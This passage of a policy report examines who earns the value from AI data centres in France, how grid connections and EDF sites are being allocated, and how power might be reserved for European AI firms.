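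The lowest figure is the most plausible. Pay in the EU, including employers' contributions, is a little under half of GDP, which is about €18 trillion. A tenth of that pay is slightly less than €1 trillion, close to Mensch's figure. European employers could spend that much, though perhaps not within three or four years. Sales of 8 trillion are not possible. Mensch told the deputies that customers usually buy a technology only if it costs no more than half of the value it creates, so AI sales of 8 trillion would require benefits worth at least three-quarters of everything the EU now produces.

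Mensch said that if Europe imports this AI, its trade deficit will grow by the full 1 trillion. That would be true only if American companies served European customers entirely from abroad and spent nothing there. His claim also suggests that a European supplier would keep the whole sum in Europe, which none could do today.

### Who gets the $20 billion

Chatelain (2026), in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d'enquête*, the committee's final report, traces the flow of money through construction, equipment, electricity, finance and the sale of computing. She finds that operators currently buy all their chips from Nvidia, with almost no value added in France. Mistral also planned to use 18,000 Nvidia chips in the first data centre of its own, south of Paris, according to OODAloop's *Fears over U.S. AI dominance boost business for France's Mistral*.

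Huang's $35 billion, spread over five years, and Mensch's model together show roughly where a year's revenue from 1 GW in France would go.

| Part of the revenue | $ billion a year | With an American operator | With a European operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia equipment | 7.0 | Leaves Europe | Leaves Europe |
| Electricity | 0.6 | Stays in France | Stays in France |
| Buildings, other equipment, staff | 2.4 | Partly stays | Partly stays |
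| Gross margin | 10.0 | Mostly leaves | Mostly stays |

With an American operator, at most $3 billion of the $20 billion stays in Europe. With a European operator, as much as $13 billion could stay. In Mensch's scenario of €1 trillion in AI spending, at least €850 billion would leave Europe if the suppliers were American and worked from European data centres, and at least €350 billion would still leave if they were European. Switching suppliers would therefore improve the trade balance by at most about €500 billion, half the figure he gave the deputies. That is still a very large sum, and it supports his view that the operator's nationality matters far more than the price France gets for the electricity.

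The estimate assumes that a European operator keeps its machines fully used, charges American prices and borrows on American terms. It also leaves out foreign shareholders. Chatelain notes that investment funds typically charge 2% of the money invested each year and take 20% of the profits, and that most of the capital for French data centres comes from outside Europe. On $10 billion of fund money, the annual fee alone would be $200 million, about a third of the site's power bill. Mensch conceded that France loses money when foreign capital comes in, as with Campus IA, the giant site planned at Fouju in which Mistral holds a small stake. But he said that Europe has nobody able to invest on that scale and could build nothing without foreign capital.

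Chatelain reaches a similar conclusion by comparing three cases. If an American hyperscaler serves French customers from a data centre abroad, France gets none of the value. If it uses a data centre in France, the country gets the electricity sales and the work of building and running the site, but the great majority of the value leaves the EU. Most of the value moves to Europe only when a European supplier provides the service, with its own or open models and at least some European funding. Chatelain takes the 10% share for electricity from Mensch's testimony, so her comparison does not independently confirm the numbers.

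She also cites a 2025 economic model by Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton that explains why a country might care who earns the margin. When foreign AI suppliers have market power, they can keep the savings that AI produces. Prices in the importing country then do not fall and local spending does not grow, so workers whose tasks AI has taken over may not find other jobs. The model assumes that AI does replace such tasks, and it does not quantify the loss. It also suggests a remedy unrelated to electricity: open models, which anyone can run and which limit what the dominant suppliers can charge.

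### What a foreign-owned data centre leaves behind

Data centres create few permanent jobs. Chatelain quotes Yoann Ferron, a recruiter at Randstad, who estimates that a 100 MW data centre creates about 30 jobs in operation. At that ratio a 1 GW site would employ about 300 people, though big sites usually need fewer staff per megawatt. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gave the committee a higher estimate of 2.5 of its own staff and 4.8 contractors per 1,000 square metres of building, or 365 people for a building of 50,000 square metres. Construction employs more people for a shorter time. Digital Realty, an American data-centre company, expected its current project in Marseille to employ 400 to 450 builders for two years.

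The Sénat, the upper house of the French parliament, credits data centres with about 50,000 direct and indirect jobs. The sector used 8.16 TWh in 2024, an average of just under 1 GW, which implies more than 50,000 jobs per gigawatt, compared with Ferron's 300. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the Sénat's includes suppliers and covers France's hundreds of existing sites, many of them small and close to the businesses they serve. Applying the Sénat's ratio to a new AI campus would greatly overstate the jobs it would create. The École de guerre économique (2026), a French school of business intelligence, found that promoters' economic arguments are often incomplete on local employment and the returns to host towns.

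Tax revenue is harder to estimate. A data centre pays local taxes where it is located, and the Sénat calls this revenue significant for the areas concerned. Corporation tax depends on where the group books its profit. Chatelain found that the big American technology groups pay very little of it in France, though the country's special tax on digital services partly offsets this. The corporation tax at stake is large compared with the cost of the electricity. At France's 25% rate, $2.4 billion of profit declared there would produce tax equal to the site's entire power bill.

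The best argument for foreign projects is the orders they could bring to French suppliers. Hélène Macela, a vice-president at the French electrical-equipment maker Schneider Electric, told The Next Web that a data centre is "not a reservoir of jobs in itself", but argued that the builders, installers, equipment suppliers, technicians and security staff around it should be counted too. Her company plans to build a factory beside SoftBank's site in northern France. Schneider sells equipment to such sites, so she is defending her own customers, but Huang's figures support her argument. They imply that about $15 billion of the cost of a one-gigawatt site does not go to Nvidia. If French suppliers won a third of that, they would receive $5 billion, which is more than the site would spend on electricity in eight years.

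Her argument shows that France gains from having data centres. It does less to show that France gains from American or Japanese ones, because a European operator would buy transformers and cooling from the same suppliers. The owner's nationality affects these orders only if European firms would not have built on the site, or would have built there much later. Macela could reply that this is the case, since few European companies can spend $50 billion. But foreign companies can also fail to build what they promise. Energy Connects' *Macron’s G7 Legacy Hangs on Fickle AI Funding and Data Centers* reports that Fluidstack abandoned its €10 billion project. Its suppliers lost whatever orders they had expected from it.

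### Why early access is worth more than a low price

The price of power matters much less to the buyer than how soon it is delivered. In Mensch's model, a 1 GW site earns a gross margin of about $27 million a day. A year of electricity costs the equivalent of three weeks of that margin, so waiting a year for a connection would lose the operator as much gross margin as seventeen years of electricity would cost. Electricity at a French site costs about €20 per megawatt-hour less than at a German one, which saves some $200 million a year, or 2% of the yearly cost.

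This overstates the loss for a company that has not yet ordered its chips, since it can also put off most of the spending. It is about right for a company whose chips are already in a warehouse, because they lose value whether or not they have power. If early movers keep the customers they win, as Mensch fears, the loss from a delay is larger.

French discussion of AI and energy has mostly emphasized access to electricity over its price. Groupe d'études géopolitiques (2025), a Paris think tank, argued that nuclear power would help French AI only if the industry had priority access to it and connection costs stayed under control. In a survey by the consultancy EY, 79% of executives named the availability of low-carbon energy as France's chief attraction (Delacroix, 2026, *Le nucléaire, atout maître de l’attractivité de la France*).

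Halving the price of electricity would cut a European operator's yearly costs by about 3%, so a reservation that offered European firms cheap electricity would cost EDF money and do little for the firms. Priority for a grid connection could be worth billions, and it need not cost EDF anything, provided the firm paid the normal price and was ready to use the power.

By the same arithmetic, higher prices would not keep American firms out. An operator with Mensch's margins could pay double for its electricity and lose only 6% of its gross margin, while a smaller European company whose machines are half idle might have to give up. France could therefore earn more from foreign buyers by charging them more or taxing them, but only until they preferred Spain or Sweden.

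Electricity might not remain a small share of the cost. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in June 2025 that the cost of intelligence "should eventually converge to near the cost of electricity", a line that *The secret sauce to win the AI race* (2025) quotes in support of France's energy strategy. That would require much cheaper chips and enough competition to squeeze AI companies' margins. A low power price would then be a decisive advantage. But Europe would have little margin to capture by using the electricity to produce AI services, so selling it to Americans would cost France much less than Mensch fears.

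## Who is getting French electricity for AI data centres now?

Almost nobody is running a very large AI data centre on French electricity yet, but many companies have secured grid connections for one. By spring 2026, developers had reserved nearly 15 GW of connections for data centres. The eight large sites already running draw little more than 0.1 GW on average. European developers hold slightly less than half of the reserved capacity. But most developers will rent their buildings to other companies, and the American hyperscalers can outbid almost anyone for the space.

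### The pledges of February 2025

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Macron announced €109 billion of private investment, €95 billion of it for data centres. More than half of the data-centre money was to come from MGX, an investment fund from the United Arab Emirates, according to the breakdown Chatelain obtained for the parliamentary inquiry. Data4, a French data-centre company, and its Canadian owner Brookfield promised €15 billion. Fluidstack promised €10 billion, and four American companies €12.4 billion between them. Companies controlled from the EU (Evroc of Sweden, and Iliad and Sesterce of France) promised only €6.9 billion, or 7% of the data-centre money.

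These pledges were not binding. Fluidstack abandoned its project in March 2026, which removed a tenth of the pledged data-centre money. Newer pledges have more than replaced that money. At the Choose France investment summit in June 2026, Brookfield raised its plans for northern France to €30 billion, and SoftBank promised up to €75 billion. European companies have also announced plans, on a smaller scale. Le Monde Informatique's *Choose France* (2026) reports that Orange, the French telecoms group, plans a €3 billion joint venture with the asset manager Morrison. The venture would build on Orange's existing infrastructure and aim for 400 MW.

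The State also picked five sites of more than 400 MW for fast-track connection to the grid. By July 2026, four had a developer or a candidate, but only Montereau, south-east of Paris, had gone to a company controlled from the EU. MGX's venture had Fouju, SoftBank had Le Bosquel, near Amiens, and Data4 was negotiating for Escaudain, near Valenciennes. The fifth site, the port of Dunkirk, took applications until mid-May. A government task force helps 57 companies with land and permits, 29 of them from outside the EU. Chatelain criticises the government for supporting all these projects alike, without considering who will operate the finished capacity.

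### EDF's land

EDF owns former power-station sites that already have good access to the high-voltage grid, and it runs its own competitions for them. It opened the first two calls for expressions of interest on 3 March 2025 and planned to offer six sites in all (EDF, 2025). Together, the sites have about 2 GW of available power, according to DCD's *EDF selects SoftBank and Eclairion to deliver AI data center projects* (2026).

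The winning developer leases the land rather than buying it. It carries out technical and environmental studies, signs a preliminary construction lease, and gets the final lease once it has its permits. EDF offers to supply electricity, but developers can buy it elsewhere. Winning gives a developer a place to build, and a grid connection several years sooner than it could get one on its own.

| Site | Developer | Capacity | Stage |
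|---|---|---|---|
| Montereau | OpCore (France) | Several hundred MW | Exclusive talks announced November 2025 |
| La Maxe and Richemont | None confirmed | Not announced | Call opened March 2025 |
| Bouchain | SoftBank (Japan) | 400 MW | Preferred bidder, studies under way |
| Loire-sur-Rhône | Eclairion (France) | 330 MW | Selected, studies to come |
| Creys-Mépieu | None confirmed | Not announced | Call opened July 2026 |

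Montereau, where EDF closed the coal plant in 2004, is the furthest along. EDF began exclusive talks on 17 November 2025 with OpCore, a joint venture between the French telecoms group Iliad and the investment firm InfraVia, according to Reuters' *EDF, OpCore to develop 4-billion-euro data centre in France* (2025). EDF expects the first part of the site to open in 2027. That would be fast, since the large data centres now running in France waited four to five years on average for their connections. EDF and two ministers presented the project as a gain for French and European digital sovereignty, but did not name a customer for its computing power.

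SoftBank announced in late May 2026 that it was working with EDF on a data centre at Bouchain, in northern France. EDF calls SoftBank "Preferred Bidder No. 1", so the award is still provisional. In the announcement, EDF's chief executive, Bernard Fontana, praised France's "competitive, sovereign and low-carbon electricity". The electricity is sovereign in that France produces it, but a Japanese company will control the data centre. Bouchain is also near Valenciennes, in an area where Chatelain reports that factories and data centres already compete for grid connections.

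At about the same time, Eclairion announced that EDF had chosen it for Loire-sur-Rhône, near Lyon. It still has to find out whether the project is feasible. Eclairion is developing the site outside Paris that houses Mistral's machines, so of all the winners it has the clearest link to a European AI company.

EDF's published selection criteria do not mention nationality. In 2025 it asked for a solid technical, legal and financial structure and a project compatible with the site and its environmental constraints. For Creys-Mépieu, east of Lyon, EDF (2026) repeats both criteria and promises an "objective, transparent and non-discriminatory" selection. The published list is not exhaustive, and at Bouchain EDF also considered the project's fit with its surroundings, so it could have given nationality some weight without announcing it. But EDF chose SoftBank for the largest site whose capacity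 it has published, so any such preference cannot have been strong.

Some press reports count three French winners in EDF's first four calls, with Mistral as the third. The announcements confirm only OpCore and Eclairion. By elimination, Mistral's site would have to be La Maxe or Richemont, in Moselle, but neither EDF nor Mistral appears to have announced an award there. EDF and Mistral did sign a five-year agreement on 28 May 2026, days before news of the Bouchain and Loire-sur-Rhône awards. EDF (2026) says the agreement covers AI tools for its engineers, maintenance teams and builders of new reactors, and mentions no site. Reporters may have confused this agreement with an award, or counted Eclairion's site as Mistral's because Eclairion already hosts Mistral elsewhere.

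Data4 is the clearest example of a data-centre company securing nuclear power itself, in a deal that doesn't involve EDF's land. It signed a twelve-year contract for a 40 MW share of the existing nuclear fleet, with deliveries starting in 2026. EDF describes the contract as the first of its kind with a data-centre operator in France. Data4 shares the costs and risks of production and expects about 230 GWh a year, an average of 26 MW and 0.25% of the 2025 surplus. EDF calls Data4 a European operator, but its Canadian owner would disqualify it under the ownership test that Mistral proposes for public purchasing.

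EDF intends to offer more land. In November 2026, La Lettre's *France's EDF plugs old power stations into data centre boom* reported that EDF was setting up a unit to make money from unused sites, beginning with former fossil-fuel plants. But even if EDF gave all 2 GW of its original programme to European firms, that would equal only about 13% of the capacity data-centre developers have reserved across France.

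### SoftBank's plans for northern France

SoftBank wants to build up to 5 GW of data centres in France. The Next Web's *France hosts the G7 with an AI pitch* (2026) puts the first phase at 3.1 GW in the Hauts-de-France region, for about €45 billion. Chatelain reports that SoftBank aims to finish this phase by 2031. Running at full power all year, it would use 27 TWh, or 29% of the 2025 surplus. Bouchain would provide only 400 MW of the 3.1 GW.

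Most of the project does not yet seem to have a grid connection. According to RTE figures that Chatelain published in July, data-centre developers had together reserved 2.9 GW in Hauts-de-France, less than SoftBank's first phase alone. Practically all of it was in Nord, Pas-de-Calais and Oise. Le Bosquel is in the Somme, so SoftBank had probably reserved little or nothing there when RTE compiled the figures. The State's fast track should help, but a site without a reservation in the spring of 2026 is unlikely to draw much power before 2030.

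According to Energy Connects, SoftBank also has many AI commitments and may not be able to finance them all. Its budget of about €15 billion per gigawatt is too small to cover most of the chips, so other companies would probably own them and decide how the electricity is used.

### The campus at Fouju

Fouju, a village of 650 people, is due to host an even larger single site. The French and Emirati governments signed an agreement on 6 February 2025, and the original plan was for 700 MW, according to Chatelain. In June 2026 the backers announced an extension to 3 GW. Energy Connects describes this as a doubling, so the plan must already have grown to about 1.5 GW. RTE's figures show 1.8 GW reserved in all of Seine-et-Marne, the department that also includes Montereau, so the extension's grid connection was no more secure than that of most of SoftBank's project.

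MGX controls the company, Campus IA, and Nvidia, Mistral and France's public investment bank, Bpifrance, hold minority stakes. Terra Daily's *France's data centre ambitions bump up against rural fears* lists the four backers side by side. The project is often linked to Mistral, and Atlantico's *Quand les recours paralysent l’avenir, le paradoxe énergétique du projet Mistral* (2026), an opinion piece from October, calls it Mistral's project in its title. Mensch told the deputies in May that his company's part was very minor and that some of the campus would supply hyperscalers.

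Campus IA finds the land, arranges permits and grid connections, and sells plots to data-centre developers. It will not run the data centres itself. The likely developer of the first part is Khazna, another Emirati company. Khazna and any later developers will probably own the computing equipment and choose their own customers. Chatelain found only two commitments to European users: a share for Mistral, whose size she does not give, and a partnership with the École polytechnique, a French engineering school.

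Bpifrance joined the venture with a mandate that was supposed to protect European interests. In its written answers to the inquiry, it cited MGX's "excellent access" to Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta as one reason for the partnership. Bpifrance was apparently counting on the same companies that Mensch wants to keep from getting the electricity, though a developer with several gigawatts to fill would naturally want such customers. MGX also owns shares in OpenAI and xAI, two of Mistral's American competitors.

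Construction had not begun when Mensch testified. Deputy Arnaud Saint-Martin pointed out that archaeologists were still excavating the fields. The regional environmental authority called the project's scale "extraordinary" and examined plans for 613 backup generators. In October, Atlantico reported that legal challenges were blocking the campus. So the delays come from planning and the courts as well as the grid.

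### What developers have reserved, and what is running

RTE's records of grid connections are better evidence than the pledges, because developers have to spend money to advance. A developer reserves capacity by signing a technical and financial proposal from RTE, and starts paying for studies. Later, usually after getting its permits and settling any lawsuits, it signs a connection agreement and pays about 30% of the connection's cost in advance. Seven projects, totalling 1.2 GW, had connection agreements, and Chatelain treats them as under construction or well advanced. Data-centre companies led five of them (two French companies and three non-European ones), and property or logistics companies led the other two.

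Reserved capacity is much larger. Developers reserved 1.5 GW in 2024, 7.7 GW in 2025 and another 3.1 GW in the first months of 2026. The table shows who held the total, in megawatts.

| Type of developer | France | Other EU | United States | Other non-EU | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property and logistics companies | 3,300 | 310 | 880 | 1,930 | 6,420 |
| Specialist data-centre companies | 1,259 | 125 | 1,340 | 1,144 | 3,868 |
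| Hyperscalers | 0 | 0 | 1,980 | 0 | 1,980 |
| Energy companies | 1,899 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,899 |
| International investors | 125 | 50 | 0 | 580 | 755 |
| All developers | 6,583 | 485 | 4,200 | 3,654 | 14,922 |

French developers hold 44% of the capacity, EU developers as a whole 47%, and non-European developers 53%. These shares contradict a figure now circulating in the French debate. Kloetzli (2026), citing the inquiry, writes in *Data centers en France* that more than 90% of the reserved power concerns non-European companies. That figure probably comes from *Synthèse rapport commission d'enquête numérique*, Chatelain's summary of her report, which puts the share of French and other European specialists at 9%. But the remaining 91% includes French property developers and energy companies, which hold more than 5 GW.

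In its faster scenario, RTE assumes that developers will complete about 60% of the projects now in the queue, and that the finished sites will use an average of 20% of their connection capacity because they fill up gradually. On those assumptions, the projects would use 15.7 TWh in 2033, equal to 17% of the 2025 surplus. Mensch's warning that there will be no spare electricity after two years would then be far too pessimistic.

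RTE has good reason to expect low use. Sia Partners' *Les data centers, révélateurs des tensions du numérique* (2026) cites RTE's finding that eight data centres connected since 2016 had contracts for 800 MW but drew only 120 MW. Chatelain puts the large sites' connection capacity at 612 MW, but even by that figure they use only a fifth of it. However, these are mostly ordinary cloud and hosting sites, whose customers arrive over several years. An AI company that has bought expensive chips will want to run them at once. If developers built 60% of the reserved capacity and used 80% of what they built, they would need 63 TWh a year, about two-thirds of the surplus.

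In both cases, France would run out of grid connections before it ran out of electricity. An unused reserved connection still blocks the next applicant, while France keeps exporting the power. This supports the weaker version of Mensch's warning, which is about rights to the power rather than its use.

France's 352 operating data centres are small by comparison, together drawing just under 1 GW on average. Their capacity is almost certainly higher than 1 GW, because the eight largest sites alone have connections for 612 to 800 MW, and the smaller sites on local networks use about three times as much electricity as those eight.

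### The owner of the building and the user of the power

RTE classifies developers by nationality, but a data centre can involve several companies. One may own the building and its grid connection, another may own the computers, and a third may rent the computing power to train models or serve its own customers. Mensch's argument is about the last two, since they earn most of the money.

DataOne's chief executive told the Assemblée nationale's inquiry that the company belongs entirely to European investors. Its most advanced French project, at Eybens near Grenoble, will house computers belonging to Core42, an Emirati company. DataOne said it can suggest that a client favour European users, but the client decides. In the United States, DataOne builds for Nebius, an Amsterdam-based cloud company that serves Microsoft. Nebius is also converting a former tyre factory at Béthune, in northern France,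 into a large AI site, and in March 2026 Meta agreed to buy $27 billion of computing from Nebius across several locations. A rule based only on who owns the building, or even the computers, could therefore reserve power for European firms that then sell the computing to American ones.

Digital Realty is American, but about 40% of its French revenue comes from customers it classifies as European. The other 60% comes from non-European customers, including 45% from hyperscalers. The European share is somewhat inflated because it includes Bleu, a French venture that sells Microsoft's cloud services.

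Hyperscalers also build for themselves. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have reserved nearly 2 GW in France in their own names, 13% of the total. In August 2026, *Microsoft obtient le feu vert pour la construction d'un data center* (Rahmoune, 2026) reported that Microsoft had received permission for a site near Mulhouse, in eastern France. Chatelain expects the hyperscalers to take most of the other developers' capacity too, because they can sign contracts worth tens of billions of euros and developers will accept the best offer. This is plausible, but RTE's records cannot confirm it because they do not identify future tenants.

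The European Commission expects Amazon, Microsoft and Google to operate 65% of data centres in Europe by 2028, Kloetzli reports. The three companies already hold 72% of the European cloud market, according to a speaker at another hearing recorded by the Assemblée nationale. The 72% is a share of the market, not of data-centre capacity, so the lower 2028 figure does not imply that the companies' position will weaken.

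Digital Realty's accounts allow a rough estimate for France. If hyperscalers took 45% of the capacity that other developers have reserved, then including their own projects they would have 7.8 GW, or 52% of the total. The real share could well be higher, because Digital Realty serves many ordinary businesses that need only a few racks of servers, while very few companies can fill a site of several hundred megawatts.

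## How could power be reserved for European firms?

France could reserve power for European firms by controlling who gets data-centre sites, grid connections or supply contracts. It could not physically set aside nuclear electricity, because power from all plants mixes on the grid. Grid connections would give the State the most control, since they are the hardest of the three to get. But a rule on connections would also have to cover the companies that use the computers. Otherwise a European landlord could get the connection and rent the building to Amazon.

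### How RTE allocates grid connections

RTE has traditionally served large customers in the order they applied. A developer could keep its place for years while it looked for permits, money and tenants. AtmoGreen Studio's *Raccordement au réseau* reports that more than 200 industrial projects, totalling about 33 GW, were waiting in October 2026. Data centres accounted for much of this, with nearly 21 GW that month, up from 5 GW at the end of 2024, according to Breizh-Info's *Centres de donnée Data centers* (2026), an article on a report by the Shift Project, a French energy and climate think tank. The think tank warns that these reservations now compete with factories' plans to cut their emissions, according to LeMagIT's *Datacenters IA en France* (2026).

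RTE describes the grid as "contractually" saturated, according to UFE (2026), the trade association of the French electricity industry. Developers have signed contracts for the remaining capacity, but many have not shown that they are ready to use it. *Pourquoi faut-il jusqu'à neuf ans pour raccorder un data center* (Loupia, 2026) reports waits of up to nine years for a connection in the most crowded parts of the Paris region, longer than it takes to get permits and build the data centre. The region's planning agency partly blames phantom projects that hold places in the queue.

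RTE wants to replace "first come, first served" with "first ready, first served", so that capacity goes to the projects most likely to be finished. It consulted the industry from January to March 2026, and AtmoGreen Studio expects the new rules to start in early 2027. Under the proposals that UFE describes, a developer would have three years from signing RTE's technical and financial proposal to get its building permit. RTE also suggested making secure access to capacity depend on how much money a developer commits, and asking for proof that the developer has bought its equipment. It raised the possibility of freezing new requests and reviewing all existing ones. UFE opposes a freeze but supports a review that would remove "zombie" projects for good.

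Removing them would help every company with a real project, including Mistral. But the new tests favour companies with money. Amazon can buy chips for a site before it has a customer, which smaller companies can seldom afford to do. If two serious projects want the same capacity, a "first ready" rule could favour the American one even if the European one applied earlier.

RTE already has faster routes for connecting very large sites. *La Commission de régulation de l’énergie approuve la procédure de raccordement* (2025), from the energy regulator CRE, presents the fast track as a way to attract electricity-intensive industry and digital companies. In March 2026, CRE's *Délibération n°2026-55* (2026) also supported temporary connections of up to 240 MW to existing lines, for three to five years, while a site waits for its permanent connection. The temporary connections are meant for sites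 above 120 MW, and the State's fast-track sites exceed 400 MW. Mensch told the deputies that Mistral often installs clusters of 40 MW and plans an 80 MW centre in France for 2027. Mistral would therefore benefit from these routes mainly by renting space in another company's data centre.

In at least one area, the State can also change the order of the queue for grid connections. CNDP's *Schema de principe de la demarche de priorisation des raccordements* (2025), a diagram for a public debate on the industrial zone around Fos, near Marseille, sets out the procedure. RTE starts it when requests exceed capacity and at least one project would have to wait more than five years. The prefect, who represents the State locally, then decides which projects come first. Data centres share the queue with factories, hospitals and new urban districts. French officials can already choose between users of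 electricity, though this procedure sorts them by project rather than by the owner's nationality.

### EDF's leases and nuclear contracts

EDF controls its own land more directly than RTE controls the grid. It can choose its tenant and write conditions into the lease. Its calls for expressions of interest lead to a construction lease, which lasts 18 to 99 years under French law, so a condition in the lease could outlast several generations of chips. But when EDF (2025) opened its first calls, it announced no condition on who may later rent the computing space.

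A long-term nuclear contract gives the customer electricity but not a place to use it. The customer typically commits for at least ten years and pays part of the price in advance. It bears a share of the existing reactors' costs and gets the same share of the electricity they produce. If they produce less than expected, the customer gets less and has to buy the rest on the market.

Data4 runs this risk with its 40 MW share, from which it expects about 230 GWh a year. The contract protects it against high market prices only while the reactors run well. In 2022 the fleet produced a quarter less than in 2025. A similar drop would leave Data4 about 58 GWh short, and the missing power would cost more than €11 million at 2022 market prices.

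Manufacturers have used a similar arrangement for much longer. Exeltium, a consortium of large industrial users, has bought power from EDF under a long-term contract since 2010. Its founders, some of them foreign-owned, were all heavy users of electricity in France. European AI companies could pool their purchases in the same way. This would help small companies that cannot each commit to a large volume, but all the members would have to trust one another to keep paying for more than a decade.

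### Which firms would count as European?

At the May hearing, Mistral's representatives proposed stricter tests than a registered office in Europe. According to the Assemblée nationale record, Audrey Herblin-Stoop said a sovereign cloud company must be free of foreign control and keep its data out of reach of American courts. She mentioned the Cloud Act, a US law that lets American authorities demand data from companies under US jurisdiction even when they store it abroad. Mensch added an economic test based on where a company reinvests its research money.

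Some companies pass one test and fail another:

| Test | Microsoft's French subsidiary | Data4 | Bleu | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered in the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Controlled from the EU | No | No, Canadian owner | Yes | Yes |
| Spends its research money in Europe | Mostly no | Does little research | Partly, since it pays for Microsoft's technology | Mostly yes |
| Out of reach of US law | No | Uncertain | Designed to be | Uncertain, since it sells in the US |

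Registration would not serve Mensch's purpose, because any hyperscaler can set up a French company. The research test is closest to what he cares about, but it is hard to apply. A data-centre landlord does little research whatever its owner's nationality, and an international group can move research spending between subsidiaries on paper. The legal test was designed to protect data and does not keep profits in Europe. If applied strictly, it could also exclude European companies that do business in America.

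Control is the most practical test of whether a firm is European, because officials can check share registers and voting rights. Mistral would pass it. Mensch told the deputies that venture-capital funds hold less than 30% of the company, and that it took American money because it could not find European funds. But control can change, as Mensch eventually wants to list Mistral on a stock exchange and other European companies may be for sale. A twenty-year reservation would need a clause returning the power to the State if a foreign group bought the company.

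### A 20% share for European players

Nicolas Dufourcq, who runs Bpifrance, said he could imagine reserving around 20% of capacity for European players, according to The Next Web. His is the only proposal with a number, but it is unclear what the 20% is a share of, and the possible answers differ widely.

| 20% of | Total, GW | Reserved, GW |
|---|---|---|
| The nuclear fleet's full capacity | 63 | 12.6 |
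| Average nuclear output in 2025 | 42.6 | 8.5 |
| Data-centre projects, October 2026 | 21 | 4.2 |
| Data-centre connections reserved by spring 2026 | 14.9 | 3.0 |
| The average surplus in 2025 | 10.5 | 2.1 |
| Available power on EDF's sites | 2 | 0.4 |
| Data centres' present average use | 1 | 0.2 |

A fifth of the fleet's full capacity would exceed the whole surplus, so Dufourcq can hardly have meant that. He may have meant a fifth of data-centre capacity, which would give European firms 3 or 4 GW. That would more than cover the 1 GW Mistral wants by 2029.

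Dufourcq's 20% quota would have little effect if RTE counted capacity by developer, because European developers already have more than that. RTE's figures from the spring show French developers with 6.6 GW, which would be 31% of the October total even if they had gained nothing since. Breizh-Info's headline gives French players only 9% of reserved capacity, which would make 20% a large increase, but the 9% probably covers only specialist data-centre companies, as a similar figure did in the parliamentary inquiry.

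A quota would therefore have to count the companies that run the computers or sell the AI services. It would leave 80% of the capacity for everyone else, so American firms could continue to take most of it. Dufourcq's bank owns shares in the Fouju campus, which will partly serve hyperscalers, and a modest quota would be compatible with that investment.

Any quota also needs a rule for capacity that no European firm is ready to use. EDF could still export the electricity, but the grid connection would stay idle while other companies waited. A deadline would limit the wait. For example, if no European firm had a building permit after three years, RTE could offer the capacity to the next project in the queue.

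### Priority in the grid queue

Giving European projects priority would let them connect to the grid first without excluding others. Groupe d'études géopolitiques wanted priority for the whole AI industry, while Mistral's policy paper comes closer to a preference for European firms.

RTE raised the possibility of some kind of priority when its consultation asked which criteria could justify different waiting times, costs or access to capacity. The possibilities UFE lists include existing customers, operators of vital importance, public services, projects that cut greenhouse gas emissions and projects of major national interest. They do not include nationality. The "major national interest" category might still help European AI companies, since the government decides which projects qualify, but the government could give the same status to SoftBank.

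UFE wants access to grid connections to stay neutral, without different treatment for different types of customer, apart from special procedures such as the fast track and a few narrow cases such as hospitals and defence. Its members include companies that sell electricity, which have little reason to turn away large customers. But it makes a fair practical point that complicated criteria can hurt industrial projects that take a long time to develop.

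Developers have already reserved much of the grid's capacity, so a priority that applied only to new requests would come too late for that share. RTE would have to apply the priority to existing reservations too, or at least to the capacity it recovers from phantom projects. In the consultation, RTE asked how far a project must have advanced to be exempt from the new rules. Its decision could matter more to European firms than the priority itself, because if it exempts every project with a signed technical and financial proposal, those firms will be competing for the remaining capacity.

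A European developer could also get round the rule by obtaining a priority connection and then transferring the contract to an American group. France Industrie (2026), the lobby for French manufacturers, supports tighter rules on transfers and suggests looking at a ban on transfers at a profit. UFE fears that strict rules would stop legitimate projects from changing partners. It would instead allow transfers only after a project reaches a certain stage. Neither proposal would be enough to reserve power for European firms, because the developer's owners could sell the company without transferring the contract. The priority would therefore have to lapse when control of the company changed.

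*Finland strips big data centers of automatic grid priority* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Finnish data centres of 10 MW or more lose their first-come status on the grid unless they generate local power. The condition doesn't depend on ownership, so an American company can meet it as easily as a Finnish one. The report dates from October 2026, and the policy has not had time to show results. France has a gentler policy for energy storage. Since 2024, RTE has offered storage sites faster and cheaper connections if they agree to adjust what they draw or supply to the needs of the grid (CRE, 2026).

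Conditions like these would help with the shortage of power on winter evenings, but they would not give European AI companies an advantage. They might even give hyperscalers an advantage, because a hyperscaler can more easily pay for its own generators and batteries or move work to another country for a few hours.

RTE's planned "ready-to-connect" zones are a better opportunity. RTE, the State, local authorities and developers would choose the zones together, and RTE could reserve capacity there before companies applied. UFE reports that digital sovereignty is one of the aims. The State could offer part of each zone to data centres that guarantee space for European firms, without changing anyone's place in the existing queue. The zones are also close to the central planning that Mensch said was missing. He blamed local councils, but Chatelain replied that councils have little say and that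 investors or the State usually decide. If she is right, the government already has more influence over sites than Mensch suggested.

### Ownership rules on EDF's land

EDF could require bidders for its sites to be under European control. This would have excluded SoftBank from Bouchain but not OpCore from Montereau, where OpCore could still rent the whole building to Microsoft.

A condition in the lease would be harder to avoid than one in the call. EDF could require the developer to reserve a fixed share of the site's power for European companies and get approval before changing tenants. If the developer broke these terms, EDF could end the lease or charge a penalty. EDF could include these terms at La Maxe, Richemont and Creys-Mépieu, where it has not confirmed a developer. It may also be able to negotiate them at sites where the final lease is unsigned.

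Leases that require developers on EDF land to rent to European firms would bring in lower rent or attract fewer bidders. Lenders prefer a tenant that is certain to pay for fifteen years, and Microsoft is a safer tenant than almost any European AI company. A developer that cannot choose its tenants freely will find it harder to borrow, so EDF might have to accept less for the land. EDF's original programme also covers only about 2 GW, so even strict leases would not affect most of the planned capacity. Still, this is the easiest design to try, because the State owns EDF and some of the contracts are not yet signed.

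### Cheaper contracts and higher taxes

EDF could offer European AI firms nuclear contracts on better terms. This would not keep American companies out, because they could buy electricity on the market or from another supplier. It also would not help the European firms much. A discount of €10 per megawatt-hour on 1 GW would cost EDF about €88 million a year and cut the buyer's yearly costs by only about 1%.

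When market prices rise, a European company with a cheap contract could also make money by leaving its computers idle and reselling the power. EDF would have to require the buyer to use the electricity in its own data centre, and would still need to know who was renting the computers. A smaller advance payment or a shorter commitment might be worth more to a young company than a discount, but either would leave EDF with more of the risk if the customer failed.

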